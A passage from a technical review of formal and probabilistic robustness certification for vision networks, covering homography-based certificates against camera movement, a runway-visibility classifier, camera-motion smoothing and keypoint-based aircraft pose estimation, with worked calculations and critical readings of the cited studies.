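None of their tasks was camera localisation, and the gains may not carry over to a pipeline with RANSAC, because a few wildly wrong outputs inflate the variance. If 95% of the noisy estimates agree and 5% lie 50 m away, the variance is 119 m². With σ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 5 m, the bound from variance alone gives a radius of 0.022, and the most favourable gradient raises it only to 0.038. The trimmed mean, which ignores how far away the 5% are, has a radius of 0.060 on the same data at P = 0.8. It also stays with the majority, whereas the mean that the higher-order method certifies is displaced by 2.5 m. Digit angles and ages have natural limits, and a network that outputs them directly seldom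 jumps across the whole range. For DSAC\*, the higher-order method would probably need either tight limits on the output or a solver that fails less abruptly.

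## Camera movement as the perturbation, tested on a runway classifier

The certificates for the Cambridge scenes cover arbitrary but very small changes to pixel values. A camera on a moving vehicle more often turns by a degree or shifts by a few centimetres, which changes thousands of pixels at once in a pattern determined by geometry. Durand and colleagues certify networks against such movements when the scene is flat. They tested image classifiers, including one that detects whether a runway is in view, so their results apply to labels rather than poses.

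### Impossible images in a noise ball

A camera with an image 32 pixels wide and a focal length of 40 pixels has a field of view of about 44°. Turning it by 1° moves the centre of the picture by 40 × tan 1° = 0.70 pixels. Where white borders black, a pixel can change by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an L∞ ball that contains the turned image needs a radius of at least 0.70. That ball also contains a blank mid-grey picture, which is within 0.5 of every image and in which no network can recognise anything.

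An L2 ball has the same problem. Suppose the image shows a white runway, 2 pixels wide and 13 pixels tall, on black ground. A 2° turn of the camera moves the runway by 1.4 pixels, which changes the image by 5.5 in L2 norm. Painting all 26 runway pixels black changes it by only 5.1, so an L2 ball large enough to include the turn also includes an image with no runway. The runway classifier that Durand and colleagues trained is meant to output "visible" for runways of more than 25 pixels and "not visible" for those below one pixel. Even a classifier that was correct on every image would change its output inside this ball, so no verifier could certify it there.

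The images the turn produces form a curve in pixel space, with one image for each angle. A separate interval for each pixel encloses this curve more closely than a ball does, but it still lets one pixel take its value for 0° while its neighbour takes its value for 2°. The toy calculation in the first section failed for the same reason. Writing the limits on every pixel as functions of the same angle fixes this.

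### From a turn of the camera to the path of a pixel

Let X be a point in the coordinates of the first camera, and let the flat surface consist of all points with nᵀX + d = 0, where n is the direction perpendicular to the surface. After the camera moves, the same point has coordinates RX + t. On the surface, −nᵀX/d equals 1, so one can multiply t by it without changing anything:

RX + t = RX − t(nᵀX)/d = (R − tnᵀ/d)X

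Converting from pixels to rays with K₀⁻¹ at the start and back to pixels with K at the end gives the homography

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K₀⁻¹.

It maps a pixel in the first view to the matching pixel in the second without needing the point's depth as an input, because the depth can be computed from the equation of the plane.

If the camera only turns, t is zero and the plane drops out, leaving H = KRK⁻¹ for a single camera. Durand and colleagues point out that this special case holds for scenes of any shape. For a turn to the side (yaw) by an angle ψ, and with u and v counted from the image centre, the pixel at (u, v) in the new image shows what the old image had at

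u₀ = f·(u cos ψ + f sin ψ)/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ),  v₀ = f·v/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ).

If the ray through the pixel makes a horizontal angle a with the line of sight, then u = f tan a and the first formula simplifies to u₀ = f tan(a + ψ). With the small camera above, a turn of 5° moves the centre pixel's source by 3.50 columns. For a pixel ten columns to the right and ten rows down, the source moves by 3.80 columns and a quarter of a row. This uneven stretching distinguishes a change of perspective from a plain shift or rotation of the picture.

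The formula is undefined when a + ψ is 90°, because the denominator is then zero. In Durand and colleagues' tests, this happens only at turns of 72° or more, far beyond the few degrees they certify.

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the method interpolates between the four nearest. In the small camera, suppose the old image has brightness 0.1 in the centre column, 0.9 in the next column to the right, and 0.5 in all columns beyond that. The centre pixel then changes as follows.

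| Turn | Source column | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1° | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1.43° | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2° | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| 3° | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 4° | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 5° | 3.50 | 0.50 |

### Fitting the bounds and making them sound

The verifier needs straight-line limits on this curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fitting procedure for rotating, scaling, shearing and shifting a flat picture. A linear program finds the upper line by minimising its average gap from the sampled values without letting it fall below any of them. With samples at whole degrees, the upper line in the example is 0.902 − 0.080ψ, which touches the curve at 2° and 5°.

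This line is not yet an upper bound, because the sampling missed the peak. At 1.43° the pixel has a brightness of 0.90, but the line gives 0.787, which is 0.113 too low.

The repair uses a limit on how fast the curve can change, its Lipschitz constant. The source point moves by at most 0.70 columns per degree, and brightness changes by at most 0.8 per column, so the pixel changes by at most 0.563 per degree. Adding the slope of the line itself gives 0.643 per degree for the distance between curve and line. At 1° the curve is 0.163 below the line, and at 2° it is on the line. Between the two, it can exceed the line by at most the average of these end values plus half the greatest possible change:

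(−0.163 + 0)/2 + 0.643/2 = 0.240.

A new sample at 1.5° gives an actual excess of 0.099 and lowers the ceiling for this stretch to 0.21. The procedure keeps splitting every stretch until no ceiling is more than a chosen tolerance above the largest excess found. The benchmark tests used a tolerance of 0.01. The procedure then raises the line by the largest excess plus the tolerance, which here is between 0.113 and 0.123. The resulting bound holds at every angle between 0° and 5°, including angles the procedure did not sample.

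One line still fits this pixel badly. At 0° it allows any brightness up to 1, although the pixel's brightness there is exactly 0.1. Two lines, one rising to the peak and one falling from it, fit much better. Averaged over the 5°, the upper limit is 0.90 for a plain interval, 0.81 for the single raised line and 0.64 for the best pair of lines, compared with the pixel's own average of 0.56. The pair cannot follow the flat stretch after 3° because the verifier needs a convex region. Batten and colleagues report that using two lines helps most when the curve has one sharp peak, and less when it has many.

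The proof holds only if the rate limit is large enough. An erratum of 23 April 2026 to the paper by Durand and colleagues lists corrections to the piecewise-linear code, including a missing term for the slope of the fitted line. In the example, omitting this term would give a rate limit of 0.563 per degree instead of 0.643, and the search could stop too early. It is unclear from the erratum whether any result changed. A formal certificate covers the network and the mathematics, but the user still has to trust the program that computed it.

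Durand and colleagues pass the finished lines for all pixels to VENUS, a complete verifier that treats each ReLU unit as a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem. The angle is also a variable in this problem, so the lines for all pixels must use the same angle.

### Speed, tightness and the networks that passed

The earlier method cannot handle perspective, so the comparison with it uses rotations within the image plane. "Gap" in the table is the average area between a pixel's upper and lower bounds.

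| Images and rotation | Reduction in gap | Time, Batten and colleagues | Time, Durand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 0.6% | 88 s | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 1.0% | 910 s | 99 s |
| MNIST, 20° | 5.6% | 90 s | 36 s |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 7.3% | 891 s | 531 s |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The new version is mainly faster. It processes many pixels in parallel, and for a 5° rotation on MNIST it needs 18 splitting steps instead of 124. Its bounds are hardly tighter for small rotations.

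Tighter bounds can help the verifier a great deal, though. When Batten and colleagues replaced single-line bounds with two-piece bounds, the share of MNIST images that VENUS verified for a small convolutional network rose from 20% to 48% under 10° rotations, and from zero to 32% under shifts. The average time for the rotations fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds because the verifier had less empty space to search.

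For camera movement, Durand and colleagues used networks from an annual verification competition and 100 images from each dataset. GTSRB, the third dataset, contains photographs of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage certified, with the number of timeouts in brackets where the paper reports it for each movement.

| Movement | MNIST, two-layer | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, wide | GTSRB |
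|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 73 (11) | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 0 |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 19 (33) | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 85 (3) | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 33 (28) | 0 |

Verification on GTSRB timed out in 178 of 600 attempts. The average verification time was 89 minutes, compared with 8 seconds on MNIST and 41 seconds for the base network on CIFAR-10.

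Durand and colleagues say the results for roll and sideways movement are good because these movements only rotate or shear the picture, which resembles the changes networks often see in training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because by their own formula vertical movement only stretches the picture along one axis, also without perspective, yet its results are close to those for forward movement. For the rotations, a plausible alternative explanation is how far the pixels move. A smallest critical angle of 72° implies a field of view of about 36°, so a 5° yaw shifts the whole picture by about 13% of its width. A 5° roll leaves the centre in place and moves the middle of each side by about 4% of the width.

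The distances in the table also need careful interpretation, because the method treats each image as a picture of level ground and the effect of a movement depends on the assumed height of the camera. A sideways step of 1 m changes the picture ten times as much from a height of 2 m as from 20 m. A handwritten digit has no real camera height, so the value used is only a convention.

### Failures, spurious counterexamples and timeouts

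An image may lack a certificate because a real camera movement can cause a wrong answer, or because the proof did not succeed. Timeouts belong to the second group. For the wide CIFAR-10 network under yaw, 6 images received a certificate, 50 timed out, and 44 had no certificate for some other reason.

Those 44 are not proven failures either. VENUS is complete for the region between the fitted lines, but that region is larger than the set of images a movement can produce, so a counterexample may not be one of those images. Batten and colleagues' results for shearing show that this happens. With single lines, 20% of images were verified and 80% falsified for their two-layer network, compared with 26% and 74% with two-piece bounds. If both runs used the same 50 images, three of those falsified with single lines were in fact robust.

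To establish a real failure, it is necessary to generate the image at a particular angle and run the network on it. With only one angle to vary, trying a thousand values takes little compute and would probably sort most of the 44 images. The paper by Durand and colleagues does not report such a search. Its tables therefore give sound lower limits on robustness, but they don't on their own support the paper's interpretation that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera movement.

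The fall in certified images with larger turns has the same ambiguity. On MNIST, the certified share drops from 76% for yaw up to 1° to 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Larger turns are harder for the network, but they also make the pixel curves more crooked and the bounds looser. Splitting the range into smaller pieces reduces this loosening. Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of MNIST images against a 30° rotation by verifying ten 3° ranges separately, though for a different network and for rotation in the image plane. Each piece requires a separate run of the bound computation and the verifier.

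The image border is another difficulty because a turning camera brings in scenery that the original image does not contain. The method fills the gap with padding, which was black in the main tests. At a 5° yaw, a black bar that no camera would record covers roughly an eighth of the picture. On CIFAR-10, replacing the black with copied or mirrored image content raised the certified share from 34% to 42% for turns up to 2.5°. For turns up to 5°, the gain was at most two percentage points. Mirrored content still produced no certificates for the traffic-sign network.

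### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues chose a task of low criticality, in line with current aviation guidance. Their classifier detects whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to land or go around. They trained a small residual network on images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. They left out images with a runway between 1 and 25 pixels in size, which made the task easier. The training included random rotations and changes of perspective but no method aimed at provable robustness.

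On ordinary test images, the network recognised 161 of 187 runways and gave 36 false alarms on 469 images without a runway. The verification used only images that the network had classified correctly. Of these, 16% were certified for camera translations of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. The paper does not break these figures down by axis or give the number of timeouts and counterexamples, so it is unclear how many of the uncertified images are real failures.

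For the translations, there is reason to doubt that most of them do. If a level camera is 100 m above the ground, moving it 10 cm to the side shifts the bottom row of a 32-pixel image by 0.1 × 16/100 = 0.016 pixels, and rows nearer the horizon by less. Even at a black-and-white edge, this changes a pixel by at most 0.016, or four grey levels out of 256. The fitting procedure moves each bound outwards by at least its tolerance. If the runway test used the same tolerance as the benchmarks, 0.01, every pixel has more than two grey levels of slack in either direction, independently of its neighbours. That slack is a small L∞ ball, which the method was meant to avoid, and networks without robust training often fail inside a ball of that size. From a height of 2 m, the same movement shifts the bottom row by 0.8 pixels and would be a serious test. The paper does not give the heights. A run with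 a smaller tolerance would show how much of the 84% is due to slack.

A rotation of 1° moves the picture by about 0.7 pixels at any height, so the 1% result depends less on the tolerance, though it is still only a lower limit. In the abstract on the conference website, Durand and colleagues call this test the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system, but a network that outputs "visible" or "not visible" cannot guide an aircraft to the runway. In the final paper, they describe the test more modestly as a case study.

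The flat-scene assumption also matters for translations. When the camera moves, buildings and trees beside a runway shift relative to the ground behind them, covering and uncovering parts of it. The homography does not model this. It also treats the sky as part of the ground plane, although a small sideways movement barely changes the appearance of distant clouds. The assumption is good for an image filled by a traffic sign or runway markings, but it would fail for a street scene like those in Cambridge.

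### Smoothing over camera movement

Scenes with depth need a different source of images. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a dense cloud of coloured 3D points, from which a program can draw the view from any nearby camera position. The method adds Gaussian noise to the camera's position or angle instead of to the image's pixels. The smoothed classifier returns the label that does best across the views from many randomly displaced cameras.

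Displacing a camera by a fixed amount and then at random is the same as displacing it at random around a shifted centre. The half-space argument from the previous section therefore applies, now with poses in place of images. For translation combined with rotation about a fixed axis, the label cannot change as long as

√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For movement along one axis, the certified radius follows the formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, but is measured in metres or degrees. Certifying against camera movement instead of pixel noise makes the certificates far more useful, because movement along one axis has only two directions, whereas random pixel noise hardly ever points in the worst direction. With noise of σ = 0.1 m, a radius of 0.1 m requires a probability of only 0.84 for the right label, if all other labels share the rest.

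The tests used 120 images from MetaRoom, a simulated 3 m by 3 m room with one of 20 objects on a table. Certification used 1,000 random camera positions per image and a 99% confidence level. The better of two smoothed networks was both correct and certified on 81.7% of images for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object, 88.3% for 7° of roll and 96.7% for 2.5° of yaw. These are moderate disturbances, since moving 10 cm from a distance of 2.8 m changes the object's apparent size by under 4%.

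Hu and colleagues also searched for camera positions at which the network was wrong, which the homography study did not do. They tried 100 positions within each range. For the smaller network and movement in depth, the search found no error for 81.7% of images, the same share that had a certificate. For the larger network and horizontal movement, it found no error for 80.0% of images, while 70.8% had a certificate. In eight of the twelve tests, the search found an error for at least four in five of the images without a certificate. The lowest share was two out of four, for the larger network under yaw.

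These figures are for the smoothed network, which needs views from many camera positions for each prediction. A robot would have to get these views from a 3D model of its surroundings or by physically shaking its camera. Hu and colleagues shook the camera on a real robot arm, using ten positions per prediction, but did not compute certificates. Smoothing increased the number of test images classified correctly under perturbation by at most four out of 114, and the gain depended on the axis.

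Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, reduced the number of views by returning to pixel noise and rendering the scene at closely spaced positions along the movement. If the spacing is fine enough, each pixel in an intermediate image matches the same pixel in one of the two neighbouring rendered images. The squared L2 distances from the intermediate image to its two neighbours then add up to D², where D is the L2 distance between those neighbours. The nearer neighbour is therefore at most D/√2 away, so a pixel-noise certificate with a radius larger than D/√2 at every rendered position covers the whole path.

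This took 3,500 views instead of 10,000 for a range of 10 mm either way, or one view every 6 thousandths of a millimetre. The method then certified at most 39% of images, against 49% for camera motion smoothing. The earlier paper reported 81.7% for smoothing over ten times the distance. Smoothing probably did worse in this comparison because the networks were trained for pixel noise. For yaw of 0.25°, the method certified about 15% of images. A variant that needs only the 3D points visible from one position certified 40% for the 10 mm range, but it required 5,900 views and an assumption about the shape of hidden surfaces. None of these certificates was tested outdoors.

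Deterministic proofs from point clouds have so far covered much smaller movements. Hanjiang Hu, Changliu Liu and Ding Zhao presented such a method in a 2023 workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*. They describe it as the first deterministic defence against camera motion and argue that probabilistic certificates can be false, which is unacceptable where safety depends on them. The MetaRoom task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives example ranges of 0.01 mm and 0.00025°. Covering 10 mm either way would take a thousand such pieces. The homography method handles 5° in one piece because it has a formula for the image and interpolates smoothly between pixels, whereas a point cloud produces thousands of small jumps. The method's contribution is this formula for flat scenes,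 since proofs about camera movement already existed.

### What a pose output would need

A certificate for a pose estimator has to follow the true pose as the camera moves. Suppose that the true yaw is κ, anywhere from 0° to 5°, and the user tolerates an error of 1°. Requiring the estimate to stay within 1° of its starting value would reject a perfect estimator as soon as κ exceeded 1°. The right condition is

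|estimated yaw − κ| ≤ 1° for every κ from 0° to 5°.

The piecewise-linear method suits this condition well because κ is already a variable in the verifier's optimisation problem, so the verifier can directly maximise and minimise the estimate minus κ. Six pose coordinates would need twelve such optimisations, compared with nine for a digit classifier, one for each wrong digit. Interval bounds on the pixels would not be enough, since they discard the value of κ that produced each image. The optimisations would guarantee accuracy for one flat scene and one range of movement.

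Network size is the greater obstacle. For CIFAR-10, computing the pixel bounds took 31 minutes on average for 3,072 values. At that rate, an input of the size PoseNet uses would take about 25 hours, and the 23-layer network would still have to be verified. A 32-pixel image like the runway classifier's would be too coarse for most pose estimates, because with a focal length of 40 pixels, a one-pixel error at a distance of 100 m is 2.5 m to the side.

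Smoothing scales better to large networks, and Hu and colleagues suggest extending it to numerical outputs by dividing them into discrete classes. Using the median from the previous section would make these classes unnecessary. Each random camera displacement is known, so one could subtract it from the corresponding estimate and take the median of the results. This would still need a 3D model of the scene. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this line of work to another continuous output, the actions of a robot that a network controls from camera images.

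A localiser with a geometric solver runs RANSAC and PnP after the network, and VENUS cannot include either because they are not piecewise-linear functions. If the network predicts keypoints, it could be verified separately from the solver. When the keypoints are the corners of a flat runway, the homography gives their correct pixel positions for every camera movement in the range. A verifier could then compare each predicted corner with its correct position as the camera moves, leaving the pose calculation to a separate geometric analysis.

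## Aircraft pose from keypoints

A prototype landing system from Boeing estimates the aircraft's pose using a keypoint network and a PnP solver. In 2023, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified the network in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. Their proofs cover only the keypoints. Later work has tried to extend the guarantee to the pose, which requires converting pixel errors into metres.

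### Keypoints that must not move

The Boeing system looks for 16 keypoints with known world positions: the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. It shrinks each image from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112, converts it to greyscale and passes it to a U-Net, a network that condenses an image and then expands it again, with shortcut connections between the two halves. Boeing's version has 75 layers, about 2 million trainable parameters and 1.6 million nonlinear units. For each keypoint, it outputs a heatmap that scores every pixel, and the system takes the highest-scoring pixel as the keypoint's position.

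The stability guarantee of Kouvaros and colleagues requires all 16 keypoints to stay at exactly the same pixels as in the clean image. For each keypoint, the pixel that scores highest in the clean image must still score higher than each of the other 12,543, so the full property involves about 200,000 comparisons between network outputs.

They extended VENUS, the verifier from the previous section, which could previously handle only networks whose layers form a simple chain. The new version first computes quick, loose bounds to find ReLU units that stay on or stay off throughout the perturbation set. It then computes tighter bounds, which take longer, for the remaining units. If the bounds are inconclusive, VENUS splits the undecided units and, after a set amount of splitting, passes what is left to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which combine yes-or-no choices with continuous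 quantities.

The test used 20 random images and a three-hour time limit. Brightness adds the same number to every pixel, contrast scales every pixel by the same factor, and white noise lets each pixel change independently up to an L∞ limit.

| Perturbation | Size | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
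| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Kouvaros and colleagues chose these sizes to include the point where results change from proofs to counterexamples, so an overall success rate would mean little. They don't report run times below the time limit or the scale of the pixel values. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the largest brightness change is about 13 grey levels out of 256, and a proof for 16 of 20 images is a useful result. The noise results are much weaker. On that scale, a noise limit of 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level, and no image passed. A noise limit of 10⁻⁸ is smaller than the gap between most of the single-precision numbers that networks usually use to store pixels,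 so a proof at that limit covers little more than the clean image.

Only the white-noise queries timed out, probably because white noise has 12,544 free variables and brightness has one. Restricting the noise to small neighbourhoods around the keypoints made proofs possible again. With a noise limit of 0.01, all images passed for neighbourhoods of size 2 and none passed for neighbourhoods of size 64.

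The counterexamples are real failures of the stated property because these perturbation sets, unlike the fitted regions in the homography study, contain only the intended images. But a keypoint that moves to the next pixel counts the same as one that jumps across the image, so the results do not show how large the resulting pose error would be. Other groups would also find the results hard to check. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an enlarged dataset of runway images, notes that landing studies of this kind typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

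### One pixel in metres

Suppose a runway is 45 m wide and a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels looks straight along its centreline. At a distance of Z metres from the near end, the runway's near edge is w = 1,000 × 45/Z pixels wide in the image. If the camera's orientation is known, the width gives the distance, and the midpoint of the edge gives the sideways position. Now suppose the network misplaces one of the two near corners by one pixel horizontally.

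| | 3,000 m away | 500 m away |
|---|---|---|
| True width in the image | 15 pixels | 90 pixels |
| Distance estimate, corner one pixel too far out | 2,812 m (188 m too short) | 494.5 m (5.5 m too short) |
| Distance estimate, corner one pixel too far in | 3,214 m (214 m too long) | 505.6 m (5.6 m too long) |
| Sideways error | about 1.5 m | about 0.25 m |

The distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is about 36 times larger at six times the distance. On a 3° glide path, underestimating the distance by 188 m also lowers the height estimate by about 10 m.

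A real solver fits all keypoints together, which reduces these errors. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, compute the resulting uncertainty for all six pose coordinates as (HᵀΣ⁻¹H)⁻¹. The matrix H records how far each keypoint moves in the image per unit change in each pose coordinate. Σ holds the uncertainty of the keypoints, which a landing system can obtain from a calibrated network, as in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026). The estimate can still be poor at short distances. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that the calculation becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude, where the runway appears almost edge-on.

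A one-pixel error matters far more on a coarse image. If the Boeing network's 112-pixel image had a 53° field of view, its focal length would be 112 pixels. The example runway would then be 10 pixels wide at 500 m, and a one-pixel error in its width would change the estimated distance by about 50 m. At 3,000 m, the runway would be less than two pixels wide. The zero-movement requirement is therefore less strict than it sounds. Valentin and colleagues note that a real system typically first crops the runway from the full-resolution image, so each pixel covers fewer metres.

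### Turning a pose tolerance into a classification problem

In 2024, Xusheng Luo, Tianhao Wei and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing reversed this calculation in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*. They started from an allowed pose error and derived how far each keypoint may move. Their test case was a parked airliner seen from above, with 23 keypoints on its body. The solver estimates the airliner's pose relative to the camera, which is the same geometric problem as estimating a camera's pose relative to a runway.

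PnP picks the pose ξ that minimises a fit error G(ξ, v), where v lists the detected keypoint coordinates. At the minimum, the slope of G with respect to ξ is zero. If the keypoints shift by δv, the pose has to shift by some δξ that brings the slope back to zero. To first order, this means

G_ξξ δξ + G_ξv δv = 0,  so  δξ = −G_ξξ⁻¹ G_ξv δv = M δv.

The subscripts denote second derivatives. M has six rows, one for each pose coordinate, and 46 columns, one for each keypoint coordinate. The user sets a tolerance ε for each pose coordinate, and keypoint errors δv are permitted if every entry of M δv stays within its tolerance.

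In this set, the permitted error of one keypoint depends on the errors of the others. The verifiers available in 2024 could not handle this dependence, so Luo, Wei and colleagues look for a large box inside the set that gives each coordinate its own limit. The box must satisfy κ|M| δv ≤ ε, where |M| contains the absolute values of M and κ is a safety factor. In the runway example at 3,000 m, a distance tolerance of 200 m allows the width to change by one pixel under the linear rule, so the box lets each corner move by half a pixel. If both corners moved 3 pixels to the right, the distance estimate would not change, but the box excludes this case.

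The next step recasts the problem as classification. If a keypoint may move by 2 pixels in each direction, the method divides its heatmap into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with one patch centred on the true keypoint. It treats each patch as a class and averages the scores within it. The verifier must then prove that the patch with the true keypoint keeps the highest average, just as it would prove that a classifier's label stays the same. The reformulation also removes the softmax, an exponential function that is difficult to bound.

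The patch averages can give a different keypoint from the network that the aircraft would use. Suppose all nine pixels in the correct 3 by 3 patch score 2, while a neighbouring patch has one pixel that scores 10 and eight that score 0. The correct patch has the higher average, 2 against about 1.1, but the neighbouring patch contains the highest-scoring pixel. Luo, Wei and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every heatmap has a single symmetrical peak. They support this with statistics from 3,000 clean and 4,000 altered images, whose heatmaps were close to symmetrical. But the certificate has to hold for infinitely many images, including any that produce a lopsided heatmap. Deploying the patch version instead would not help, because positioning the patches requires knowing the true keypoints.

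### Which images the 2024 certificate covers

The perturbation set is the convex hull of a clean image and several altered copies, meaning all weighted averages of these images. If the copies are a slightly brighter and a slightly darker version, the hull contains every brightness in between. If each copy has a vehicle pasted in at a different place, the hull contains blends with several partly transparent vehicles, but not an image with one solid vehicle halfway between two of these places. Luo, Wei and colleagues state that the set does not cover camera movement either.

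A hull made from four altered copies has only four free quantities, however large the image is. This helped make it possible to verify a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters, a much larger network than Boeing's U-Net. Most of the tests used a smaller network with about 657,000 parameters and 64 by 64 pixel inputs. The basic tolerance was 10° for each angle, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third. The table gives the share of images certified for the small network with κ = 1, with the mean verification time in brackets.

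| Change to the image | Basic tolerance | 1.5 times the basic tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Objects beside the airliner, 2 altered copies | 55.0% (38 s) | 88.5% (12 s) |
| Objects beside the airliner, 4 altered copies | 55.3% (73 s) | 85.5% (23 s) |
| Objects overlapping the airliner, 2 altered copies | 42.2% (82 s) | 74.1% (31 s) |
| Objects overlapping the airliner, 4 altered copies | 28.0% (109 s) | 50.4% (60 s) |
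| Brightness, up to 2 grey levels either way | 56.0% (223 s) | 88.5% (65 s) |
| Contrast, up to 1% either way | 56.0% (176 s) | 87.4% (49 s) |

The percentages count only images whose estimate was acceptable before any change. For the ResNet-18, the altered copies contained small squares of random pixels. At the larger tolerance of 15°, 6 m and 30 m, the method certified 93.5% of images when the squares were away from the airliner, taking about 5 minutes per image. When the squares were on the keypoints, it certified 94.0%, taking about 26 minutes per image.

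The certificate measures error relative to the pose computed from the true keypoints. A truck beside the airliner does not change the airliner's pose, so the certificate is meant to guarantee the accuracy of the whole system, which the 2023 study did not attempt. This guarantee is only as reliable as the conversion from pose error to keypoint error.

### Whether the linear step is a bound

The linear rule is an approximation, as the runway example shows. At 3,000 m, it equates one pixel of width with 200 m of distance, so a tolerance of 200 m allows the width to change by one pixel. But when the runway appears one pixel too narrow, the error is 214 m. A verifier could correctly prove that the width never changes by more than one pixel, and the certificate for 200 m would still be false. The discrepancy grows with the tolerance. For 1,000 m, the linear rule allows a change of 5 pixels, but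 a runway that appears 10 pixels wide instead of 15 gives a distance of 4,500 m, an error of 1,500 m.

The safety factor κ can compensate for this. In the example, the smallest sufficient value for a tolerance T is 1 + T/Z, which is 1.07 for T = 200 m and 1.33 for T = 1,000 m. There is no such simple formula for a full pose, and raising κ greatly reduces the certified share. With two altered copies beside the airliner, the share fell from 55.0% to 16.9% when κ rose from 1 to 1.5.

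A sound version would add a limit on the curvature, much as Durand and colleagues raise their fitted lines by the largest possible violation. The second derivative of the distance with respect to the width is 2 × 45,000/w³, which is at most 32.8 m per square pixel between 14 and 16 pixels. A one-pixel change can therefore shift the estimate by at most 200 + 32.8/2 = 216 m, which is a valid bound because the true maximum is 214 m. A sound version for PnP would need bounds on the second derivatives of all six pose coordinates over the whole box of keypoint errors. It would also need a proof that the solver cannot switch to a different local minimum, because limiting the curvature around the original solution does not rule this out.

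Luo, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the linear step is approximate, and they tested it by sampling. For each of 3,000 images, they moved all keypoints to 5,000 randomly chosen corners of the permitted box and ran the solver. With κ = 1 and the basic tolerance, 99.9% of the resulting poses were acceptable, and about 15,000 of the 15 million samples failed. Under the linear model, no corner of the box can violate the tolerance, so each failure is a counterexample to using the model as a bound. No samples failed at half the tolerance, and 1.2% failed at twice the tolerance.

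The paper concludes that a certified image is robust "with high probability", but this probability refers to randomly chosen corners of a 46-dimensional box. The box has 70 trillion corners, and random ones are mostly harmless because the individual errors partly cancel. If all 46 coordinates contributed equally, the linear model would predict a typical pose error of 1/√46, or 15%, of the tolerance, so it is surprising that any sample failed. Perhaps a few keypoints dominate the pose, or the solver sometimes settled on a different solution. The most dangerous corners are easy to find because, for each pose coordinate, the signs in the corresponding row of M give the direction to move each keypoint. Twelve solver runs per image would test all of these corners, but the paper reports results only for random ones.

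In the sampling, only about 3 in 100,000 randomly drawn pose errors within the basic tolerance had keypoint errors that fit inside the box. A real pose error moves all the keypoints in a coordinated way, and the box rarely contains such movements.

*Object Pose Estimation With Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) avoids the linear step. It converts sets of possible keypoint positions into a set of poses and computes an upper bound on the worst-case pose error. The keypoint sets come from calibration data and contain the true positions with a chosen probability, so the guarantee is statistical and does not cover every image in a perturbation set.

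### Verifying all keypoints together

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, remove the box. They compute a set that contains every heatmap the network can produce on the convex hull. A MILP solver then looks for heatmaps in this set whose highest-scoring pixels violate the joint limits on the keypoints. If it proves there are none, the keypoints are certified; if it finds any, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that no image produces. The method works directly with the highest-scoring pixels, so it does not need to assume symmetrical peaks. Discarding pixels that can never score highest reduces the problem from about 94,000 binary variables to around 50 for objects beside the airliner.

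The table compares this joint proof with the 2024 method on the small network. It also shows the share of images for which 100 random samples from the hull produced no violation, which estimates the highest share that any proof could verify. One altered copy was used for objects beside the airliner and four for objects overlapping it.

| Tolerance | Beside: no violation sampled | Beside: joint proof | Beside: 2024 method | Overlapping: no violation sampled | Overlapping: joint proof | Overlapping: 2024 method |
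|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 4 m, 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| 5°, 2 m, 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 46.8% | 0% |
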